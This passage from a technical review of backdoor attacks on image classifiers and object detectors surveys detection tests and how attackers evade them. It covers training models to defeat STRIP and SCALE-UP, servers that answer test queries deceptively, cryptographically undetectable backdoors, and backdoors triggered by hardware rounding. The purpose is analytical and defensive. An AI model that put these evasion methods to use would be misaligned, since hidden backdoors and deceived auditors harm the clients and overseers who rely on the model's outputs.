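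The auditor treats the image as triggered if the score exceeds a threshold *T*. Suppose somebody sends two photographs of ships, one of them with a trigger for "horse":

| Pixel values multiplied by | Ship without a trigger | Ship with a trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (original) | ship | horse |
| 3 | ship | horse |
| 5 | ship | horse |
| 7 | aeroplane | horse |
| 9 | aeroplane | horse |
| 11 | bird | aeroplane |
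| Score | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

With *T* = 0.6, only the second photograph raises an alarm. With five copies, the score can take only six values, so the auditor can adjust the false alarm rate only in coarse steps.

Some triggers survive this treatment because black pixels stay black and white pixels stay white at any factor. A black-and-white patch therefore looks the same while the photograph around it brightens toward white. Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that covers more than patches, but it treats the network as a much simpler model. It also assumes nearly as many triggered training images as clean ones, although their experiments poisoned only 5% to 10% of the training images.

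The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for SCALE-UP without any clean images to calibrate it. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes.

| Backdoor | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, Tiny ImageNet | SCALE-UP, Tiny ImageNet |
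| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.936 |
| Patch, training labels left correct | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.904 |
| Patch that varies in place and appearance | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| Adversarial pattern over the whole image (TUAP) | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.501 | 0.943 |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image (ISSBA) | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.948 |

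AUROC can hide a high false alarm rate. If 5.5% of clean images scored higher than every triggered image and the rest scored lower, the AUROC would be 0.945, but catching even one triggered image would mean falsely rejecting 5.5% of clean images. Guo and colleagues noticed that images in some classes keep their labels under brightening more often than images in others, which causes false alarms. Correcting for this with 100 clean images per class raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.928 to 0.933.

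### When the trigger does not dominate the image

Both tests assume that the trigger affects the classification more than the rest of the picture does. They alter the picture in different ways, so they fail in different cases.

Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor meant to work on only seven of the ten classes. The trigger made the model classify 98.2% of images from those classes as horses, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending in content from other classes can disable such a backdoor, and the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped after blending. On backdoors limited to particular classes, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.617 for STRIP, which blends images, and 0.971 for SCALE-UP, which doesn't.

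STRIP also does no better than guessing on warped images and on ISSBA's invisible patterns, probably because blending destroys the delicate pattern that the model has learned to recognise. An experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this explanation. When they replaced brightening with random noise in their own test, its score also fell to 0.497 on warping and 0.421 on ISSBA. The size of the trigger doesn't explain the failure, since STRIP worked well on a faint "Hello Kitty" picture that covered the whole image.

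SCALE-UP works well only when the model has learned its trigger thoroughly. When Guo and colleagues poisoned only 0.4% of the training images, the backdoor worked less than 70% of the time. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 for the triggered images that fooled the model, but they reported only that it was above 0.8 for all triggered images. They also warn that the test may fail on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, where the model recognises clean images so firmly that brightening doesn't change their labels either. STRIP did well on both of those tasks. The warning makes the Tiny ImageNet results harder to interpret, because even the clean models had accuracies as low as about 40%. With a more accurate model, more clean images might keep their labels when brightened, causing more false alarms.

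SCALE-UP also did poorly on Berta and colleagues' semantic backdoors, although judging whole models from clean images is a harder task.

Attackers who know the tests can train models to evade them. Gao and colleagues evaded STRIP by adding blended triggered images with random labels to the training data, and the backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. But the model's predictions for blends of clean images also became less certain, scoring above 3.0 bits, compared with an average of 1.11 for a comparable model. Guo and colleagues trained a model not to assign brightened triggered images to the target class, which lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467, but a little random noise disabled the resulting backdoor. An auditor can look for the first kind of evasion by checking the scores of clean images, and for the second by sending a slightly noisy copy of each suspicious image.

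A dishonest server has an easier way to evade STRIP and SCALE-UP, because their blended and overexposed pictures look nothing like ordinary traffic. The operator could answer the first query with the target class and return varied, uncertain answers for the altered copies. The two methods therefore suit a service that unknowingly runs a backdoored model much better than one that cheats deliberately.

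### Removing one region at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a newer test, TRIM, which looks for the opposite sign. TRIM replaces one part of the image at a time and checks whether the label changes. If the model labels someone wearing the trigger glasses "A. J. Buckley", painting over the glasses should change the label to the wearer's own name.

TRIM first divides the image into regions with a segmentation program. It skips any region larger than a quarter of the image, because that region is probably the main object and removing it would change the label anyway. It fills in each remaining region from its surroundings and queries the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then fills in all the marked regions together and returns the classifier's label for the resulting image. TRIM needs only the classifier's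 labels and no clean images.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a subset with ten classes. They report false alarms and how often the attack still worked after the repair, but no true positive rate, though we can calculate a lower limit for it. If TRIM misses a trigger, the image reaches the classifier unchanged and the attack still works, so there can't be more missed triggers than attacks that succeed despite TRIM.

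| Backdoor | Dataset | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Successful triggers caught, at least (%) | False alarms (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two triggers in one image | CIFAR-10 | 91.56 | 3.45 | 96 | 5.16 |
| Trigger in several separate parts | CIFAR-10 | 88.21 | 2.03 | 98 | 2.92 |
| Different trigger for each image | CIFAR-10 | 98.12 | 16.34 | 83 | 5.06 |
| Semantic trigger (VSSC) | ImageNet-10 | 91.61 | 5.13 | 94 | 6.19 |

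TRIM is weakest against triggers that differ from image to image, which are harder to isolate in one region. It can also fail when two triggers for the same class appear together, since removing either one leaves the other active. Patterns spread over the whole image should also be a problem, because no small region contains them. The paper reports good results for "blended" triggers, but describes the triggers in that comparison as 3 by 3 pixels, so they may have been faint patches rather than patterns covering the whole image.

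For an ordinary BadNets patch, the repairs lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.1% to 78.7% on ImageNet-10. A client who only wanted a warning could keep the original label and treat a change of label after the repair as an alarm.

### Judging the model from its class counts

None of these tests can find a backdoor until somebody sends a triggered image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes DistScan, which uses clean images to judge the whole model. It works on object detectors, which find several things in one picture and give each a box, a class and a confidence score. (An input-level test for these models also exists. TRACE, from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), checks whether the objects found in a suspicious picture stay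 consistent when the picture changes.)

An object detector first produces a large number of overlapping candidate boxes. A final step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. DistScan reads the candidates before that step, because a clean detector's candidates fall into classes in roughly the same proportions as the objects in its training data. Training in a backdoor disturbs those proportions, even for pictures without a trigger. The test goes as follows:

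1. Run a set of clean images through the detector and collect the candidates.
2. Discard candidates with a confidence below 0.0005.
3. Count the rest by class and divide by the total, which gives a distribution *B*.
4. Do the same with the number of training objects in each class, which gives *R*.
5. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between *B* and *R*, and flag the model if it exceeds a threshold.

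Suppose the training objects are 50% cars, 30% people and 20% signs. A clean detector whose candidates are 48% cars, 32% people and 20% signs has a divergence of 0.0003 nats from that mix. A backdoored detector with 35%, 25% and 40% has a divergence of 0.025 nats, nearly a hundred times as much. The excess of signs would also suggest that signs are the target class. Wang and colleagues found that backdoors aimed at one class raised the count for that class.

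DistScan was tested on 216 backdoored and 72 clean object detectors, using the YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN architectures and the PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO datasets. The backdoors made the detectors misclassify objects, overlook them, or report objects that weren't there, throughout the image. DistScan caught between 83% and 100% of the backdoored models in each of the 12 settings. It raised no false alarms in 11 settings and flagged one of 18 clean models in the other.

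An auditor should expect worse results in practice. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same models they were testing. The same 18 clean models produced a false alarm in the test of one attack but not the other two, so the threshold must have differed between attacks. An auditor wouldn't know which attack to expect. Even with no false alarms among 18 models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. Wang and colleagues also kept only backdoors that made the detector fail almost completely on triggered pictures. In 18 further settings with other attacks and detectors, the average AUROC was 0.87.

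### Could it work on classifiers?

Wang and colleagues didn't test classifiers. The nearest equivalent for a classifier would be to average its posterior vectors over many clean images and compare the average with the class proportions in its training data. This would work only under several conditions.

The backdoor would have to measurably change the model's answers to clean images. Suppose it moves 0.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images into the target class, raising that class's share from 10% to 10.5%. The divergence is then about 0.00003. If the auditor picks 10,000 images at random, chance differences in the number from each class produce a divergence of about 0.0001, three times as much. The auditor could avoid this by using equal numbers from each class, but models without backdoors also make more mistakes in some classes than others. Larger shifts would be easier to detect, such as those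 from the natural-pattern backdoors of Lee and colleagues, which probably move 3% to 5% of all images into the target class.

The service would also have to return its low probabilities. An accurate classifier's top-1 labels mostly repeat the class proportions of the images the auditor sends, so they reveal little about the training data. In DistScan's own tests, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.05 reduced the accuracy for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 96.3% to 71.3%. A classification service that rounds its probabilities to two decimals discards the same kind of information. (Hosted object detectors have this problem too, since a client normally sees only the boxes left after filtering.)

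Finally, the auditor would have to know the training class counts, and a clean model would have to reproduce them. Customers of a ready-made service usually don't know the counts, though customers who supplied the training data do. Accuracy also depends on the choice of images. DistScan's accuracy on the same Faster R-CNN models fell to 67.6% when it used whole photographs instead of cropped objects. For classifiers, pictures from outside the task might work best, because Berta and colleagues' backdoored models put many kinds of them in one class. But a clean model may also put such pictures in some classes more often than others, and the auditor would need other clean models to find out what is normal.

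### Choosing a test

The table shows what each test requires. The query counts are in addition to the client's original request.

| Test | Needs a triggered image in hand? | Other requirements | Outputs needed | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | yes | a set of clean images | probabilities | 100 per image in most tests, though 10 were enough for traffic signs |
| SCALE-UP | yes | none | labels | 5 per image |
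| TRIM | yes | software to divide and repair images | labels | about 4 per CIFAR-10 image and 50 per ImageNet-10 image, plus one for the repaired image |
| DistScan (object detectors only) | no | clean images and training class counts | candidates before filtering | one per clean image (200 or 800 for Faster R-CNN) |

TRIM tests fewer regions as it processes more images because it stores the regions it has already checked. After 1,000 images, it had to test only 10% of the regions in CIFAR-10 pictures and 28% in ImageNet-10 pictures. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) presents HTell, which needs no images and can be used by an auditor who has the model's weights. HTell feeds random noise directly into the model's head and looks for signs of a backdoor in the head's response. A client of a hosted classifier can't access that part of the network.

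SCALE-UP is the better first test for a client who pays per query, because it needs 5,000 queries to check 1,000 images, while STRIP would need 100,000. If SCALE-UP flagged 100 of those images, running STRIP on them would add 10,000 queries and should remove many of the false alarms. However, SCALE-UP often catches warped images, and STRIP would then probably clear them.

Instead of testing every image as it arrives, clients can store images with the answers they received and test only those that led to a loss or a suspicious event, such as the door camera's photograph from the night of a break-in. Testing so few images makes it practical to use 100 queries or more on each, but this works only while the service is still running the same model.

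## Backdoors that output tests cannot find

The trojan that He and colleagues tested was easy to find because it changed many of a face recogniser's answers to ordinary faces. But in 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier without an efficient tester being able to find a single input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. This holds even if the tester can send any inputs it chooses to both versions. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

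The attacker can use a secret key to change any input very slightly and get the answer they want. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company then privately charges applicants to tell them how to adjust the last digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan.

### Why finding the backdoor would mean forging a signature

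A digital signature is a number that shows who wrote a message. The writer computes it with a secret key, and anybody can check it with a matching public key. A signature scheme is secure if nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new message in a reasonable time, even after seeing many valid ones. Mathematicians haven't proved that secure schemes exist, but online banking and software updates depend on digital signatures.

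Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoored classifier gives the same answer as the original unless part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. A tester who could find an input on which the two versions differ could therefore also forge signatures. If forgers can do no better than guess, and one guess in 2¹²⁸ succeeds, a tester sending a billion images a second would need about 10²² years to find such an input.

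Choosing the test images more cleverly doesn't help. Sensitive samples and images near a decision boundary don't reveal this backdoor because it doesn't shift the boundary. Comparing full posterior vectors reveals no more than comparing labels, since the original calculation runs unchanged unless the input contains a signature.

The backdoor is also what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable. Someone who has seen many inputs in both original and triggered form is no better at making a new triggered input than someone who has seen none. The definition is comparative because many classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. A client who catches one triggered image can show others that the model misclassifies it, but cannot use it to make another.

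### Testers who can see the weights

Even with the weights, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the two versions differ. Someone who inspects the weights may still be able to see that the network contains a signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. The theorem therefore applies to testers who see only outputs.

A separate result covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of network, random Fourier feature networks and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Both draw their first layer of weights at random. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient tester can then tell the resulting network from one trained honestly. For the Fourier networks, this assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie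 modern encryption, are hard to solve.

This backdoor is easy to copy, unlike the one based on signatures. The trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who has seen it used can use it too.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem applies to testers who have to find a triggered input themselves. A client who compares answers live doesn't need to find one, because the attacker supplies it. When the attacker sends a signed image to the service model, a clean reference model that receives the same image will normally still give its usual answer, which will differ from the service model's. A verification model distilled from the service model should remain clean as long as none of the distillation images carries a signature, because the service model gives the same answers as the original model on those images.

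An owner who has kept the original weights can also compare them with the host's file. Any added backdoor changes the file, even if output tests cannot detect it. The owner needs to know that the server runs this same file, and a dishonest host could lie about that.

This attack probably works better with uploaded files than with cameras, because the signature has to match the rest of the image and somebody standing in front of a door camera can't control every pixel. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could help the trigger survive some noise, but an intruder would still need much more control over the image than a pair of glasses gives.

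The theorem shows that a sufficiently careful attacker can evade output tests. The tests can still be useful against attackers who poison training data, as in most of the experiments so far, because those attackers usually leave traces.

### A hidden backdoor in trained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents Sparse Backdoor, an attack meant to hide a backdoor in a normal trained classifier from testers who can see all its weights. The attack changes some weights in the last, fully connected layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24/255 of the brightness range.

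The attack relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection. A tester receives a set of random points with *d* coordinates each and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

*N*(0, *I*) or *N*(0, *I* + *θvv*ᵀ)

In the first, the points spread equally in all directions, while in the second they spread slightly more along a hidden direction *v*, which involves only *k* of the *d* coordinates. The parameter *θ* measures how much more. Researchers believe that no efficient method can tell the two apart when *k* is at most about √*d* and *θ* is small enough. With 512 coordinates, *k* could be as large as 22, and there are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 coordinates from 512. This belief depends on another unproven belief, that it is hard to find a moderately large group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network.

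"Undetectable" has a narrow meaning here. Choudhary and colleagues add random noise to some of a clean model's weights and call the result the clean reference. It gives the same label as the original model on 97.17% to 99.97% of images. They prove that, under their assumptions, an efficient tester's advantage in telling the backdoored model from this reference shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. They don't give a rate, so the proof can't be used to calculate the advantage for a network of a particular size.

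Choudhary and colleagues argue that any detector that flags the backdoored model must also flag clean ones. But those clean models contain added noise, and honest providers rarely deliver such models. An auditor might be happy to reject every model whose weights show signs of this noise, if those signs can be found. Choudhary and colleagues would call such a detector unsound because it flags some harmless models, but their proof doesn't rule it out.

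They also tested three existing detectors that use the weights. Neural Cleanse, like K-Arm, searches for a small pattern that pushes images into one class. FeatureRE looks for a trigger's effect on the features inside the network, and UNICORN searches both inputs and features. Each cell below gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, from ten backdoored models and ten clean references. SVHN is a dataset of house number photos.

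| Dataset and network | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 0.40 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.00 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.40 |
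| SVHN, vision transformer | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.70 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 0.20 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.00 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.00 |

FeatureRE flagged nearly every model in three settings and none in the other six. Choudhary and colleagues report a mean advantage of 0.12 across the three detectors, but they count a detector that does worse than guessing as if it did better. When Youden's *J* keeps its sign, it averages −0.01 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.14 for UNICORN. UNICORN flagged 28 of the 90 backdoored models and 15 of the 90 clean ones, so it may detect this attack slightly better than guessing.

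The models' ordinary outputs are more revealing. The backdoor lowered average accuracy by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, while the noise alone lowered it by at most 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 references averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6) and the backdoored versions 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3). If both are normally distributed, a cut-off at 85% would flag about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the references. This doesn't contradict the proof, which is about the limit of very wide layers. An auditor would need to know what accuracy to expect, as an authority that has trained its own pool does.

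An owner with an exact copy would find most of these backdoors quickly. If accuracy falls by 8.5 points, at least 8.5% of labels have changed, and 34 random test images give a 95% chance of including one whose label changed. The vision transformer on CIFAR-10 lost only 0.2 points, so the owner might need about 1,500 images.

Comparing answers live should also work. The trigger sent 99.5% of images to the target class in the backdoored CIFAR-10 ConvNets and 0.3% in the clean ones, so the two models would give different labels for at least 99% of triggered images. The difference was smaller on SVHN, where the trigger often fooled the clean model too. The rates there were 75.5% and 28.6%, so the labels would differ for at least about 47% of triggered images.

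### Backdoors activated by the computer

Some backdoors are triggered by how the machine running the model rounds numbers, rather than by a pattern in the image. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behavior depends on such results.

They started from a classifier of handwritten digits. One of their networks had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and another had the reverse. Three more were sensitive to the order in which numbers are added, which varies with the software library, the processor and the number of images the computer processes at once. The table shows the accuracy of two of them.

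| Library and processor | Network A, one image at a time | Network A, ten at a time | Network B, one image at a time | Network B, ten at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The third network of this kind worked normally in all eight environments, although an order of additions that activates its backdoor exists.

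An auditor who tests network B on any machine with PyTorch sees a good classifier, because the condition that activates the backdoor never occurs there. Comparing files doesn't help if the provider supplied the backdoored file, since the file on the server is identical to the one the auditor tested. Szász and colleagues also ran ten configurations of verification programs, which are meant to prove that small changes to an image can't change its label. All ten missed the precision backdoor and the third order-sensitive one. The programs analyze either the exact calculation or the arithmetic of the machine they run on, and the deployed network may match neither.

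An auditor who queries the deployed service tests the network on the machine that customers use, but the results can still depend on how many images are processed together. On a GPU with PyTorch, network A fails on single images and works on batches of ten, so an audit that sends images in bulk could pass a service that fails for customers who send one at a time. Once activated, these demonstration networks get nearly everything wrong, which users would notice immediately. But Szász and colleagues point out that the same mechanism can switch on any behaviour, and an attacker could use it to switch on an ordinary backdoor with a trigger.

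Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, made the effect much more selective. Their attacker picks an ordinary ImageNet photograph and alters the model so that the photograph gets one label on one type of graphics processor and a different label on another. They tried this 100 times for each pair of processors, using five Nvidia configurations and three networks. In 32-bit arithmetic, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair except one, whose two processors gave bit-for-bit identical results with ResNet-18. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of the original performance. A company that checked a suspicious photograph on its development machines could therefore see the correct label while its production servers kept giving the wrong one.

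The attack works for only a few chosen photographs per model. Its success rate stayed above 50% with up to four, but larger sets made it ineffective. A service could also defend against it by requiring a high probability for a match, because rounding can change the label only if the top two classes are almost tied. A door that opened only for a match with a probability above 0.9, for example, should stay closed. But an owner who saw the label differ between processors might well dismiss it as a harmless rounding difference. Discarding test images whose labels vary between processors is sensible, but it would also discard this evidence.

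Fixed-point arithmetic would help against both attacks because it adds numbers as integers, which give the same total in any order unless the total exceeds the available range. Szász and colleagues mention it as a way to make verification match the deployed network. It loses some precision, and the provider has to agree to run the model that way.

### Proving which model ran

An auditor who can't trust the server can ask for evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof, that it ran the declared model. The server commits to a set of weights and then proves, without revealing them, that they produced a particular answer from a particular image. The provider then couldn't switch to a clean model when it recognised a test query, because tests and customer requests would have to use the same weights. This would make a test with a few hundred ordinary images fairer.

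These proofs are still slow to produce. Zhu, Ye and colleagues, in *Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information*, cite a system called zkCNN, which takes 88.3 seconds to produce a proof for VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, and 59.3 milliseconds to check it. If the server proved each answer separately, 1,000 answers would take it about a day. It could do this for an occasional audit, but a minute and a half per answer is too slow for a system that unlocks doors.

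Trusted hardware is much faster. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for small devices such as cameras with a built-in microcontroller. With each answer, the device's trusted hardware signs a proof that the intended code ran to completion on the intended model, that the input came from the device's own sensor, and that this run produced the answer. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the photograph. On a development board, the system added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. The guarantee depends on the hardware being sound, and the paper excludes physical attacks on it.

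Neither kind of proof shows that the declared model is free of backdoors, and neither does Anchuri and colleagues' check. Kiri and colleagues assume a trusted provider, and note that a provider has no need to forge results because it can choose the model. Checking that the photograph came from the camera doesn't stop an intruder from wearing the trigger. A hardware proof also doesn't rule out a backdoor that rounding activates, because the device did run the declared model.

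A proof of honest training would come closer to ruling out these backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss requiring the provider to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their backdoor for simple networks changes only those numbers. The client could supply the numbers, the provider could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together if at least one is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also requires someone other than the provider to specify the training, so it doesn't suit customers who are paying for the provider's expertise.

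### Inspecting the inner layers

Zhu and colleagues' own method, published in 2025, checks a service by looking at the signals inside the network. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *h*(*X*) + *h*(*Y*) − *h*(*X*, *Y*)

Here *h* is entropy, and *h*(*X*, *Y*) is the joint entropy of *X* and *Y*. As a network trains, the mutual information between its inputs and the outputs of its inner layers changes along with its accuracy. A trusted auditor records both at several points during training and fits a regression. The auditor can then use the regression to estimate the running service's accuracy from its inner-layer outputs, without the correct labels. The auditor also measures the mutual information between neighbouring layers, and between the layers and the final answers, to check that the answers came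 from the network.

This can reveal a provider that has substituted a cheaper model, exaggerated its accuracy or made up answers. The provider must cooperate during training and then hand over data that a hosted service normally keeps private. Computation grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the number of samples, so checking twice as many images takes four times as long.

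Zhu and colleagues didn't design the method to find backdoors, and it would probably miss most of them. A backdoor present before the auditor's first measurements becomes part of the normal profile. If someone adds one later, a single triggered image among thousands would hardly change the mutual information, because the auditor estimates it from a whole batch. An auditor with this much access could instead look for unusual signals in individual images, but the results for sparse backdoors are a reason not to treat a clean inspection as proof that the model has no backdoor.

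### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

Even if nobody can reliably detect a backdoor, an owner might try to remove any that exists. The simplest way is to train the model a little more on clean images. Choudhary and colleagues did this with the last layers of their backdoored models, using a number of images equal to 1% of the training set. On SVHN, the backdoor's success rate for ResNet-18 fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, it stayed above 99% for the ConvNet and the vision transformer through all 20 passes. The ConvNet's accuracy still recovered from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, so an owner who watched only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the cleaning had worked.

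An attacker can also make further training useless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard method of training. The owner would notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

Another option is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's outputs. If the distance between two inputs is much smaller than the noise, their averaged outputs are nearly the same, so a small trigger can't change the answer much. This takes only a few extra queries and doesn't require the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that the averaged model stays nearly as accurate as the original if the true answers vary smoothly, but more noise means more error. The owner has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and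 an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. In the worst case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor also makes the model useless on clean inputs.

Averaging over nearby inputs fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers to all of them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax authority whose fraud detector contains a secret list of favoured people. Every small variation on such a person's tax return gets the same false answer, and the list is too short to affect the overall accuracy.

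Their solution is to work out the answer from inputs that look random, which the attacker can't have prepared for. For example, suppose the correct answer for an input (*a*, *b*) is the linear function 3*a* + 2*b*. For (1, 4) it should be 11, but a backdoor makes the model return 0. The owner picks a random input, such as (2, −1), and adds it to the suspicious one to get (3, 3). The model returns 15 for (3, 3) and 4 for (2, −1). Subtracting gives 11, the correct answer, and the owner never has to send the model the input that triggers the backdoor.

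If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, an estimate made from two of them is wrong at most 2% of the time. The median of five independent estimates is then wrong less than once in 12,000 times. In practice, both inputs also have to resemble the data on which the model is accurate, and much of the mathematical work is in choosing inputs that do.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that such methods work when the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. These methods correct one answer at a time, to within a small error. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce a whole clean model. All the methods access the suspicious model only through its outputs and assume nothing about it that the owner can't check, so they work even on backdoors that nobody can detect. They need extra queries, and some also need a set of correctly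 labelled examples. A method is useful only if it takes less work than training a new model.

The guarantees depend entirely on what is known about the true labels, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no secure method can work for every kind of data. Photographs are hard because the sum of a picture of a cat and a random picture isn't a natural photograph, and no known rule recovers "cat" from the labels of the sum and the random picture. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually work on practical models.
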